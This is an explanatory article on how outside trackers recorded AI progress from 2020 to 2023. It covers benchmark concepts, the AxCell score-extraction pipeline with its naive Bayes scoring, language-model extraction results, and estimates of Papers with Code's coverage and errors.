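# Tracking AI progress from outside the frontier labs, 2020–2023: Papers with Code, MLPerf, the State of AI Report and Our World in Data

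## Who tracked AI progress outside the labs, and what each one counted

Papers with Code was a website that gathered test scores from research papers. MLPerf is a recurring contest that measures how fast computers run artificial intelligence (AI) workloads under common rules. The State of AI Report is a yearly slide deck on AI research, business and politics. Our World in Data is a free online publication of charts and articles, which has covered AI since December 2022. These sources were outside the leading AI labs only in a loose sense, since engineers at Google and Baidu helped found MLPerf and Facebook bought Papers with Code in December 2019. Still, each put the work of many organisations side by side, whereas a lab's announcement mainly covers its own work.

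In 2022, an official or journalist who wanted to know how good AI systems were could look at Papers with Code, which had tables of the best scores on thousands of tests. MLPerf measured the speed of the hardware. Investment was harder to track. The State of AI Report covered startup funding each October, and for most of 2022 the other source was the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University that also added up investment. Our World in Data did not publish its article on AI investment until 29 March 2023, according to the dates on its topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The State of AI Report also closed with forecasts, and a few months after the 2022 edition, Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) went through what AI experts expected about human-level AI.

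### Benchmarks, scores and chips

Most claims about how good an AI system is are based on a benchmark, a fixed test made up of a dataset or workload and a scoring rule. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) says a benchmark usually consists of one or more datasets and metrics, where a metric is the quantity the scorer computes.

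ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the standard example. Its 2012 edition has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019). During training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers over repeated passes through the examples until its answers fit them. Validation then tests the model on images it has not trained on. The usual metric is top-1 accuracy, the share of those images for which the model's first guess is the right label. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* also gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The first MLPerf contest set a target of 74.9% top-1 accuracy, or 37,450 of the 50,000 images.

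A percentage score can mislead without knowing what guessing would achieve. On a test with two equally common answers, random guessing scores 50%, so, as Ott and colleagues point out, the useful scale starts there and not at zero. A score of 60% is therefore poor on such a test, but it is far above chance on ImageNet, which has a thousand possible labels and where blind guessing would get about one image in a thousand right. The top of the scale may also be below 100%, because some test items are labelled wrongly. Researchers often quote a human baseline as well, which is the score people get on the same test, and headlines about "human-level" AI normally compare a system with that baseline.

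The state of the art is the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark up to a given date. If four papers, a year apart, report accuracies of 70%, 74%, 73% and 76%, the state of the art in those years is 70%, 74%, 74% and 76%. A new result can improve it but not worsen it, so a mistaken high score stays at the top until someone beats or removes it. A leaderboard ranks the reported results for one combination of task, dataset and metric, and its top entry is the state of the art. Each entry is a result tuple of task, dataset, metric and value, for example image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 74.9%.

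A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that the test no longer distinguishes between systems. Ott and colleagues suggest that continuing to use a saturated benchmark may be worse than dropping it, because the remaining gains come more and more from tuning models to the quirks of that one dataset.

MLPerf measures the performance of AI hardware, including accelerators. These are chips built or adapted for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). For training, MLPerf uses time to train, the time a system needs to train a specified model to a specified quality. Mattson and colleagues explain why throughput, such as the number of images processed per second, doesn't work as a measure for training. Some shortcuts, such as storing numbers at lower precision, speed up each step but leave the finished model less accurate,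 and the drop in accuracy may appear only late in training. A hypothetical chip that completes 20% more steps per second but needs 30% more steps to reach the target quality would take about 8% longer (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08), despite its higher throughput.

### Why a lab's own announcement was not enough

A lab that announces a record chooses the test, the rival system and the human score it compares itself with. A Wired article reposted by Strategic Study India (2017) gives an example. Microsoft had announced that its speech recognition software matched human transcribers. IBM and Appen, a company that supplies speech data, then measured people again and found that they made fewer mistakes than Microsoft had assumed. Microsoft had to cut its error rate by a further 12% before it could claim parity again. Readers who saw only the first announcement had no way of telling that its human baseline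 was too easy to match.

Research papers can also overstate progress by comparing new models with weak earlier ones. In *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Ruder pointed to ten language modelling papers submitted to the 2018 edition of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Each compared a new model with a baseline, the best earlier model its authors considered. All ten used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, but the baselines' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, varied dramatically from paper to paper. An author who picks a weak baseline, by accident or otherwise, reports a large improvement. Ruder hoped that an accessible table of best scores would make such comparisons harder to justify.

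Speed claims for hardware were no easier to compare. Many groups timed their systems on ResNet-50, an image classifier, but they used several slightly different versions under that name. Mattson and colleagues say this prevented comparison of the earlier claims, since two published times could be for different amounts of work. The problem was becoming urgent for buyers. On 2 May 2018, *AI Gets New Benchmark* (Merritt, 2018) described a flood of new accelerators coming to a market that had no agreed way to measure them. DAWNBench, an earlier contest, had timed training to a set accuracy but let entrants change so much that the hardware was hard to compare.

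### The forerunners

An earlier attempt to keep a common record was the AI Progress Measurement project, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, launched in June 2017 (Davis 2017, *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*). In its launch post, EFF complained that there was no good single place to find the state of the art, and said it needed to know which kinds of AI to start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety issues. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, sorted results on games, vision, speech and language into problems, metrics and measurements, partly by hand and partly by merging lists that other enthusiasts kept. The project was active only during 2017.

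Sebastian Ruder's NLP-progress did similar work for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Ecosyste.ms' *NLP-progress* dates the project to 22 June 2018. Ruder started it because the EFF project and the AI Index covered only a few language tasks, and a wiki run by the field's association was not being maintained. Anyone could add or correct a score by submitting a change to the public repository.

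The AI Index first came out in 2017 and is the only one of these forerunners that grew into a large institution. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the first edition drew on the academic publisher Elsevier, job sites such as Indeed and Monster, the company database Crunchbase and the EFF. Its funders included Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) lists its intended readers as policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public.

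### Founders, dates and sources of the four trackers

| Tracker | Began | Founders | What it counted | Where the data came from | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | 2018 | Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor | Best published scores by task and dataset; papers with public code | Research papers, through staff annotators and volunteers; other free score tables | Website with leaderboards |
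| MLPerf | May 2018 | Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and UC Berkeley | Speed of AI hardware and software, first of all time to train | Entrants' own runs under common rules | Results for each dated round |
| State of AI Report | June 2018 | Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth | Developments in research, industry and politics; forecasts | Material the authors selected | Yearly slide deck |
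| Our World in Data (AI pages) | December 2022 to 2023 | Max Roser, who began the publication in 2011 | Long-run series such as AI publications and investment | Outside data suppliers | Charts and articles |

Three of the four date from 2018, though "began" means something slightly different in each row. When van der Laken (2018), in *Papers with Code*, came across the site in December of that year, it was a list of papers with public code, which Stojnic and Taylor had made in their spare time. Its record of scores began slightly later. Tian (2019), in *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features*, reported on 5 February 2019 that the site had added more than 500 leaderboards and over 950 tasks. Entrepreneur First gives 2018 as the founding year of Atlas ML, the company behind the site. Facebook's purchase came in December 2019, as Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility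 updates* (2020) confirms. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, closed the site in July 2025, and Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, describes a revival that began in May 2026.

MLPerf began with a meeting of industry researchers and academics early in 2018. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) says everyone there had doubts, because training is partly random and runs on extremely diverse software and hardware. MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* dates the first meetings to February 2018, the launch to 2 May and the first results to 12 December. The May launch was more of an announcement, since Merritt wrote that day that an initial version would be ready for use in August. The first results came from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. MLCommons, the consortium that now runs MLPerf, launched on 3 December 2020 with more than 50 founding members. By then, MLPerf had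 received over 2,000 results.

The *State of AI Report* archive dates the first edition to 29 June 2018 and the second to 28 June 2019. The third came out on 1 October 2020, and later editions have kept to October. Changes between the 2019 and 2020 editions therefore cover fifteen months rather than a year. Benaich, who writes the report, runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Hogarth co-wrote the report up to 2022.

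Our World in Data began covering AI more than a decade after the publication was founded. Its AI topic page lists five articles published between 6 December 2022 and 29 March 2023, and gives 2023 as its own citation year. Roser wrote the page with Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino and Veronika Samborska.

### Four ways of making a record

The trackers differ most in how they get their numbers. Papers with Code collected reported results, which its annotators copied from papers. Copying takes little work, so the site could offer hundreds of leaderboards within months of starting, but it repeated any errors in the papers and missed papers that nobody had annotated. A tracker's coverage is the share of relevant published results it contains.

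Entrants in MLPerf's stricter class must all train the same model to the same quality, and they publish their code so that others can study and repeat the run. This takes far more work per result. The first round had seven benchmarks, while Papers with Code had 500 leaderboards two months later. Entry is voluntary, so MLPerf has no figure for a chip that nobody enters.

The *State of AI Report* is a review that depends on its authors' judgement. Hogarth and Benaich (2022) ask readers to treat it as a compilation of "the most interesting things" they have seen. This lets them cover matters that no leaderboard tracks, such as the number of safety researchers at large AI labs, which the 2022 edition put at about 300. Other competent editors would have picked different things, however, so a development's absence from the report is weak evidence that it did not matter.

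Our World in Data mostly republishes data that others have gathered, and it names the source. One of its charts shows the number of scholarly publications on AI per year, as counted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) adds up CSET's country figures into regional and world totals, so even the world total includes only the countries that CSET covers. CSET also decides what counts as an AI publication.

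In practice the trackers mixed methods and copied from one another. Papers with Code's *sota extractor*, a program for gathering score tables, imported the EFF data and NLP-progress. The AI Index used EFF data in 2017, and in 2019 it cited a Papers with Code leaderboard beside its ImageNet chart. EFF had itself merged a list of speech recognition scores kept by the researcher Gabriel Synnaeve. A score could pass from a paper to Synnaeve's list, then to the EFF notebook and on to Papers with Code, without anyone running the test again. A figure that appears in three of these places may therefore come from a single test, and the place to check it is the paper where it first appeared.

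## Collecting published scores: how Papers with Code built its leaderboards

Most lines on a Papers with Code leaderboard started as a number in a table in a research paper. To rank it, the site needed a result tuple of task, dataset, metric and value. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the site's own extraction software, uses the 2019 paper on EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, as its example. That paper gives the tuple (image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844) for the model EfficientNet-B7. It also gives (image classification, ImageNet, top-5 accuracy, 0.971) and (image classification, Stanford Cars, accuracy, 0.947), so it adds a line to three leaderboards.

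Someone still has to put the number into a standard form, because another paper might print the same ImageNet result as 84.4, or as an error rate of 15.6%. The four fields also leave out useful details, such as what data the model learned from and how many times the authors ran the test. Singh, Alam and colleagues (2024) note in *LEGOBench* that a leaderboard could show further details beside a score, including the year, the size of the model and a link to its code. But two results with the same task, dataset and metric went on the same leaderboard, whatever else differed between them.

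### Who entered the scores

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Papers with Code used software to follow the major conferences and seven subject categories on arXiv, the free server where machine learning researchers post their papers. The software then matched papers with code on GitHub, a site for sharing programs. Collecting scores took more work. The team scraped score tables from other sites and annotated many computer vision and language papers by hand, and users entered a large part of the rest. Users added whatever interested them, so a popular benchmark could have many people updating it while an obscure one had nobody. The site also missed some applied work, such as machine learning for medicine, because much of it appears in journals behind paywalls.

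In December 2020 the first newsletter from Papers with Code (2020) thanked six volunteers by name and "hundreds of other contributors" for tasks, methods, benchmark results and code links. For papers on arXiv, the site had a labelling interface where annotators attached result tuples to each paper. Kardas and colleagues took 5,406 results for 733 papers from this interface, about seven per paper. Each result was linked to the table cell that held the number, so a checker could go straight to the cell instead of searching the whole paper.

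arXiv also sent people to the site. On 8 October 2020, as Price (2020) reported, arXiv added a Code tab to the pages of its machine learning papers. Papers with Code had built the tab, which showed the authors' own program and any versions that other people had written. In December it reached every field on arXiv, and the announcement that Price (2020) reposted in *Scholarly Publishing* mentions a surge in edits from people submitting code for their papers. Authors now had a selfish reason to visit the site, since their code would appear next to their paper. A link to code is not a score, however, and nothing obliged an author who added one to fill in the results as well.

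Papers with Code accepted reported results wherever the model came from. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and has since set up its own leaderboards, requires the model to be publicly available on its platform, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). Papers with Code could therefore include results from labs that never released their models, but nobody else could test those results.

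A Creative Commons licence allowed others to reuse the whole collection with credit and on the same terms, and the notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Papers with code datasets* offer the full dataset for download. Other programs could also query the site through an API. Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) lists separate addresses for papers, datasets, methods and evaluations, where an evaluation was a paper's score on a given dataset and metric. The API stopped when Meta closed the site in July 2025, but a last snapshot of the data is still on GitHub.

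### How large the site was

*Measurement in AI Policy*, published in September 2020, summarises a talk in which the founder of Papers with Code, Robert Stojnic, said the site had more than 120,000 papers, of which 23,000 (about 19%) had code, and more than 2,500 leaderboards. In December the site was tracking code and other material for over 600,000 papers because it had added physics, mathematics, astronomy and other fields, so the fivefold increase in papers does not mean that the number of benchmark scores grew as much.

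Singh and colleagues downloaded the leaderboards in June 2023 and counted 11,470, more than four times Stojnic's figure. The leaderboards covered 1,660 tasks and 3,666 datasets and had 70,559 entries, an average of about six each. The largest, for top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, had 863. Singh and colleagues ran a ranking test that required at least three distinct papers per leaderboard, and could use only 4,409 of the 9,847 leaderboards they had matched to arXiv papers. On a leaderboard with two entries, the "state of the art" is just the better of two papers that someone entered. Even benchmarks with many papers had large gaps in their records, and Ott and colleagues estimated that the site had about a third of all state-of-the-art results.

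### AxCell, step by step

Kardas and colleagues counted more than 33,000 machine learning papers on arXiv in 2019, and the number had grown by around 50% a year since 2015. Even if only half of the 2019 papers reported benchmark results, at seven each they would contain about 115,000 results, more than the site had collected from all years by June 2023. In his talk, Stojnic asked whether a fully autonomous program could do the collecting. The team tried to automate part of it with AxCell, which came out in 2020 after Facebook had bought the site.

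AxCell extracts the tables from a paper's LaTeX source, the text file used to typeset the paper. A small language model, trained on the text of arXiv papers and then on 1,400 tables labelled by people, sorts them into three types. Leaderboard tables hold the paper's main results and comparisons with other work. Ablation tables compare versions of the paper's own method, for example with one component removed. AxCell discards all other tables, such as those listing settings or dataset sizes, as irrelevant.

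Next, AxCell labels the cells in each remaining table. A cell may name a dataset, a metric, a model that the paper introduces or a model from earlier work, and all other cells go into a fifth class. A cell's text, such as "ULMFiT", is often too short to classify on its own. So AxCell searches the paper for sentences that contain the text and replaces it with a blank. In a sentence like "On TREC-6, ___ significantly improves upon training from scratch", the context shows that the blank is a model. Hiding the name stops the classifier from memorising well-known models. The classifier also uses the cell's position and style, such as bold type.

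AxCell then gathers context for every number. The nearest context is the labelled cells in the same row and column, followed by the table's caption, the passages that refer to the table, the abstract and finally the whole paper. AxCell uses all of these because a paper might name its task in the introduction, mention the dataset in the caption and give the metric only at the top of a column.

With this context, AxCell scores every leaderboard on a fixed list according to how well it fits the number. It uses naive Bayes, a method that multiplies the probabilities of separate clues as if they were independent of one another:

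P(leaderboard | clues) ∝ P(leaderboard) × P(clue 1 | leaderboard) × P(clue 2 | leaderboard) × …

A clue is a word that could refer to a task, dataset or metric, together with the place where it occurs. "SST-2", for example, points to the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences that a model has to label positive or negative. A clue may also be noise, because papers mention plenty of datasets that have nothing to do with a given number. AxCell therefore estimates from training examples how often words in each kind of place are noise, and computes

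P(clue | leaderboard) ∝ n × P(entity | noise) + (1 − n) × P(word | leaderboard)

where n is the noise rate for that place and the entity is the task, dataset or metric that the word suggests. The last term is inversely proportional to the number of entities that share the word, so a word that fits only one dataset counts for ten times as much as a word that fits ten.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a table's caption mentions SST-2 and the body of the paper mentions IMDb, another set of film reviews. The noise rate is 0.1 for captions and 0.8 for the body, P(entity | noise) is 0.1, and P(word | leaderboard) is 0.5 when the word fits the leaderboard and 0 when it does not. For the SST-2 leaderboard, the caption contributes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46 and the body 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, for a product of 0.0368. For the IMDb leaderboard, the caption contributes 0.01 and the body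 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, for a product of 0.0018. If the two leaderboards were equally likely beforehand, SST-2 now has a probability of about 95%, because the caption's lower noise rate gives it more weight than the body.

In the last step, AxCell filters out numbers that belong to earlier models and any links that score below a threshold. If several numbers from a paper remain for one leaderboard, it keeps the best one, either the highest accuracy or the lowest error rate. It then applies a second threshold to remove the weaker remaining links.

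### What the tests of AxCell found

To test an extractor, researchers compare its output with a list of results that people compiled from the same papers. Precision is the share of extracted results that are right. Recall is the share of listed results that the extractor found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This is always nearer to the lower of the two, so an extractor cannot get a high F1 by returning only a few safe results or by returning everything. Micro F1 is calculated from all the results pooled together. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each group, such as each paper or leaderboard.

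The earlier method to beat came from *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores* (Hou, Jochim and colleagues, 2019), which also introduced a test set built from NLP-progress, Ruder's list of language scores. Kardas and colleagues used a version of that set with 77 leaderboards of at least five papers each, keeping only the papers with LaTeX source. They scored the earlier method on the same papers, from its published predictions. On complete tuples, AxCell had a precision of 27.4% and a recall of 24.4%, for a micro F1 of 25.8, compared with 7.5 for the earlier method. When the programs only had to name the right task, dataset and metric, without the value, the scores were 61.9 and 59.2. Both programs were fairly good at identifying a paper's leaderboards, and most of the difference between them lay in finding the right number. That was harder for Hou and colleagues'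 program because it read PDF files, in which the structure of a table is difficult to recover. On the other hand, AxCell had not trained on that test's list of leaderboards.

On a harder test set from the site's own labelling interface, AxCell had to choose among 3,445 leaderboards. Its precision was 37.4%, its recall 23.2% and its micro F1 28.7. The set had 2,802 results from 516 papers, so AxCell would have found about 650 of the results and made roughly 1,740 proposals, almost 1,100 of them wrong. The test left out another 2,604 results from the interface because their leaderboards were not on AxCell's list. Counting them would lower recall to about 12%. The true precision may be somewhat higher than measured, because a correct result that the annotator had overlooked would count as a mistake.

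Publishing this output directly would have filled the leaderboards with errors, so Papers with Code kept human annotators involved. An annotator selected a number in a table, AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards and converted the value to the standard form, and the annotator chose one of the leaderboards.

Kardas and colleagues tested this linking step separately, on tables whose types and cells people had already labelled correctly. The right leaderboard was among the program's five suggestions for 81% of results in speech recognition and 97% in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image by what it shows. The top suggestion was right for 67% and 72%. Segmentation papers are easier because they mostly report on the same few datasets in similar ways. The team had also written lists of helpful words by hand for just these two tasks, which raised the scores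 a little. Without those lists, the top-five figures were 76% and 93%. That is still accurate enough to save an annotator a lot of scrolling through thousands of leaderboards, even though a person has to make the final choice.

### Choices that every collector has to make

AxCell could only place a result on a leaderboard that somebody had already defined. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, call this the closed domain. In the open domain, the program has no list and takes whatever tasks, datasets and metrics it finds. A closed list keeps the record tidy, but it lacks new benchmarks, which a tracker of AI progress particularly needs, until someone adds them. Without a list, the collector has to merge different names for the same thing. Papers call one metric for summaries both "ROUGE" and "RGE", and a program that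 treats these as different metrics will split one leaderboard into two, each with its own state of the art. Someone starting a record today would probably do best with a closed list and a regular review of the names that the program could not place.

AxCell kept only each paper's best result for each leaderboard, as did Hou and colleagues. To see what this loses, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *MetaLead*, annotated every result in the main text and tables of 43 papers. They recorded 3,568 results, whereas Şahinüç and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Performance Tracking*, had collected 295 best results by hand from the same papers. More than half of the 3,568 results, 1,919, were for baselines, the older or simpler methods that a paper's authors compare their own with. A buyer might care about these. In one example from *MetaLead*, the best system for finding names in text scores 91.62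 and a baseline scores 90.20, and the baseline may be much cheaper to run.

Keeping all the results also shows how fairly authors treat their rivals. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collects results for models that learn from networks, such as molecules or citation links between papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly better score already on record elsewhere. This figure partly depends on whether methods with the same name really are the same, which Ritzert mostly assumes, but a collection of only the best results could not have revealed the problem. Keeping everything makes the record about twelve times as large, going by the 43 papers, and the leaderboard confuses readers unless each line is labelled as a baseline, a new method or a variation.

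A collector also has to choose which file to read. LaTeX source keeps a table's rows and columns intact, and Kardas and colleagues found it for 94,616 of the 104,723 arXiv papers they gathered, or 90%. But Ritzert found about 80% of the papers from three leading conferences in 2022–2024 on arXiv, so a collector who reads only LaTeX misses roughly a fifth of them. PDFs exist for almost everything, and Timmer, Wan and Hou think the difference between the formats matters less now that tools for converting PDFs have improved. Ritzert still used LaTeX in 2026 and plans to add PDFs later. Neither format helps with scores that appear only in a graph, since reading a value off a curve is unreliable.

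### What language models changed

AxCell needed a separate component for each step partly because the language models of its time could only read short passages. Large language models can read a whole paper and return complete tuples from a single prompt, but in a 2025 review of the field, Timmer and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved. Language models sometimes invent results, so a collector needs to check each tuple against the paper. Giving the model a selected part of a paper could also work better than giving it the full text. When Şahinüç and colleagues had GPT-4 extract scores, its F1 was about 70, while programs that only had to name the task, dataset and metric typically reached an F1 above 80.

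The MetaLead test of January 2026 was stricter. It gave eight language models the 43 papers and counted a result as correct only if six fields matched exactly: task, training dataset, test dataset, metric, score and type of experiment. The best F1 was 48.9 with a closed list and 30.0 with an open one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with a closed list, reached 92.7 on the scores alone, so reading the numbers was no longer the main difficulty. But one wrong field made the whole result wrong. If each of the six fields were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would be right only 53% of the time. Exact matching also counted harmless differences as errors, such as writing "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" for "CoNLL-2003 English". The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

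Timmer and colleagues also reran AxCell on their papers, and their results table gives it a precision of 14.45, a recall of 79.69 and an F1 of 76.37. These figures are inconsistent, because that precision and recall would give an F1 of about 24. The recall and F1 are identical to AxCell's scores for naming the task alone, which are in another table, so this looks like a copying error that even a perfect extractor would have reproduced.

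Ritzert got much further by limiting his program to one research field and a closed list of 111 datasets. One language model call screens a paper by its title and abstract, another finds the tables with relevant results, and a separate call for each dataset extracts the numbers. By 15 October 2026 the program had collected 27,723 results from 885 papers. It worked with a fairly modest model, a compressed version of Gemma 4 26B, which anyone can download, and processed about 20 papers an hour on two graphics cards.

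| Test | Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' language papers with LaTeX source, 77 leaderboards | Hou and colleagues, 2019 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| The same papers | AxCell, 2020 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| Papers with Code's own set | AxCell, 2020 | 37.4 | 23.2 | 28.7 |
| MetaLead, closed list | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| MetaLead, open list | o4-mini | 37.2 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
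| Ten graph-learning papers | Ritzert's program, 2026 | 99.2 | 63.9 | 77.7 |

Apart from the first two, the rows come from different papers with different rules, so the table does not measure progress as a single leaderboard would. The last F1 is calculated from Ritzert's precision and recall, which he measured on only ten papers after removing rows he knew to be incompatible. But the gap between 37% and 99% precision is too big to attribute to the choice of papers. At 99%, a person can check a sample instead of every line.

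Ritzert's program still missed more than a third of the results, mostly by design. It initially found 96.1% of the datasets on which the ten papers reported results, but a check that rejects any result whose comparability is doubtful cut this to 62.1%. The language models copied numbers almost perfectly. When Ritzert ran six of them on the same papers and compared their numbers pair by pair, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons differed by more than rounding, excluding one dataset with confusing units. The models differed in which rows they included. In one table with 26 results, three of the six skipped the same nine rows, apparently because they classified them as ablations, although Ritzert thinks these rows belonged on the leaderboard. He adds that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable.

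Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found similar evidence outside machine learning. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, they report that most leading models extracted data well from research articles that an expert had supplied, but had trouble with scientific context. When the models had to find the articles themselves, they missed some and made others up. The authors recommend that experts decide what counts as evidence, that several models extract the same data independently, and that researchers settle any disagreements. For a leaderboard, this would mean spending human time on the rows that one model included and another skipped.

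The 2026 revival of Papers with Code works along these lines, on a small scale so far. When a user submits a paper, AI fills in its tasks, code link and results. Niels reported about 3,000 results one week after the launch, compared with 70,559 on the old site in June 2023. He began with prominent papers already known to hold records, so he mostly avoided the difficulty of finding the right papers. In his Hacker News post *Reviving Papers with Code*, Niels (nielz_r) wrote that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that he verifies the results himself for now.

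## Checking a collected leaderboard: gaps, errors and worn-out tests

Checking each entry by hand, as Niels does, keeps wrong numbers off a leaderboard but cannot reveal results that nobody entered. Estimating what is missing takes a separate study. For Papers with Code, the fullest attempt came from Ott and colleagues, who examined 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language, using a copy of the site's data from 30 July 2022.

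### How much was missing

The researchers picked 20 datasets at random from those on the site, ten for vision and ten for language. The papers that introduced these datasets and all the papers that cited them came to 7,595. From the citing papers they drew 365 at random, and checked whether each one reported a score that was the state of the art at the time. Most papers cite a dataset without testing anything on it, so only 14 of the 365 did. The rest is arithmetic:

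14 ÷ 365 = 3.84% of papers with a new best score

3.84% × 7,595 ≈ 291 such papers in the whole pool

95 ÷ 291 ≈ 33%

Papers with Code already had the best scores from 95 of the papers, about a third of the pool.

The estimate of the site's coverage is imprecise because it is scaled up from only 14 papers. Ott and colleagues chose a sample of 365 to get a margin of error of five percentage points, but that margin applies to a share near 50%. For a share near 4%, the margin is about two points, half of the share itself. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 2.3% to 6.3% for 14 out of 365. The pool could then contain from 175 to 481 papers with a new best score, and the site's coverage could be as low as 95 ÷ 481 = 20% or as high as 95 ÷ 175 = 54%. Estimating the share to within a fifth of its value would have required reading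 about 1,800 papers, a quarter of the pool.

The study also leaves some doubt about what the 14 papers are. According to the study, the researchers looked for state-of-the-art results that the site did not have. If they left out papers that the site already covered, the 291 are only the missing papers. The total is then 291 + 95 = 386, and coverage falls to 25%, with an interval of roughly 16% to 35%. Under either reading, the site probably had less than half of the record-setting papers for these datasets.

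The estimate also leaves out benchmarks missing from the site, since all 20 datasets came from it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) measured that gap for language research. It listed the text datasets used in 500 papers from leading conferences, 50 for each year from 2013 to 2022. Only 172 of the 622 datasets (27%) were on Papers with Code. Many of the others were obscure, since 495 of the 622 appeared only once in the sample. Weighting the datasets by how often researchers used them would probably give a higher percentage.

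In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) searched Papers with Code for 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 58.9% of them. These papers had received 89.3% of all the citations, so the average paper on the site had almost six times as many citations as the average missing one. The missing papers were therefore mostly minor. But a paper could be on the site without its scores, and Koch and colleagues warn that their check does not cover this. Papers listed without scores would help explain how the site could have 59% of the papers but only a third of the best results.

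### When a third is enough

Ott and colleagues considered a third sufficient for "meaningful aggregated analyses", partly because of the finding about citations. They also say that their study is mainly about how researchers use benchmarks, and less about how capable AI has become. That limit is sensible, because many gaps are acceptable when comparing how quickly language and vision researchers adopted new tests, as long as the gaps are similar in both fields.

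An incomplete leaderboard can lag behind the current record on its benchmark. If the site caught each new record with a probability of one third, independently of the others, the top of a leaderboard would be two records behind the state of the art on average. At 20% coverage it would be four records behind, and at 54% a little less than one. Popular benchmarks were probably better covered than this, but it is worth searching for newer papers before quoting the top score of a leaderboard with few entries.

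Gaps also distort trends when they change over time. In the study by Koch and colleagues, the site had 38.9% of the conference papers from 2015 and 68.8% of those from 2020. If researchers had published 1,000 papers in each year, the site would have shown 389 and 688, an apparent growth of 77% in a field that had not grown. Ott and colleagues found that the number of active benchmarks, those with any new result in a given year, started to rise in 2013 and peaked in 2020 at 432 for language and 1,100 for vision. Some of that rise must be due to better record-keeping. The end of the series understates activity. More benchmarks seem to have been dead in 2021 than in any other year, but Ott and colleagues attribute this partly to the date when their data stopped.

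### Wrong entries and thin tables

Some of the scores on the site were wrong. Annotators checked AxCell's suggestions because Kardas and colleagues found that most of its raw results were wrong, but people made mistakes too. *Efficient Performance Tracking* gives the example of a 2018 language paper with six results, of which the site had only two right. The site lacked the paper's scores for finding names in German, Spanish and Dutch text, and it listed the score for chunking, the task of dividing sentences into phrases, under the Penn Treebank instead of CoNLL-2000. One paper is not enough to estimate the overall error rate, but it shows that a misfiled score can do more damage than a missing one, because it can become a false record on the wrong leaderboard.

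Ott and colleagues found a more systematic error when they sorted the site's metrics by whether a higher or lower score is better. The data were consistent for 662 metrics, but another 87, or 12% of the total, had higher as better on some benchmarks and lower as better on others. If three successive papers report error rates of 20%, 15% and 12%, and the leaderboard treats higher as better, the state of the art stays at 20% and the leaderboard shows neither improvement. The researchers corrected the directions by hand, then inverted all the lower-is-better scores so that improvements always appeared as increases. Anyone who works with the raw data would have to do the same.

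The links between papers and datasets were also noisy, because the site connected a paper to a dataset if the dataset's name appeared several times in the text, even if the paper had not used it. Koch and colleagues therefore dropped every link where the paper and the dataset had no task in common, then restored those links to see what would change. Without them, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. With them, the number of uses rose to 78,289 and the number of institutions fell to nine. Every cleaning rule should be tested this way, because a conclusion that depends on the rule will change when the discarded rows are restored. The test cannot detect bias due to papers that were never on the site.

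Even correct entries may be too few to show a trend. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues think that missing entries on the site explain part of this, but that many benchmarks were never widely used. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most used 22% appeared in as many papers as the remaining 78%. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used datasets from that year with 20 of the least used. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the others were released with their own leaderboard. Half of the popular datasets and a fifth of the others had a first or last author from a leading company or university. With only 20 datasets in each group, it is hard to tell whether researchers chose the popular ones for their quality or for the famous institution behind them.

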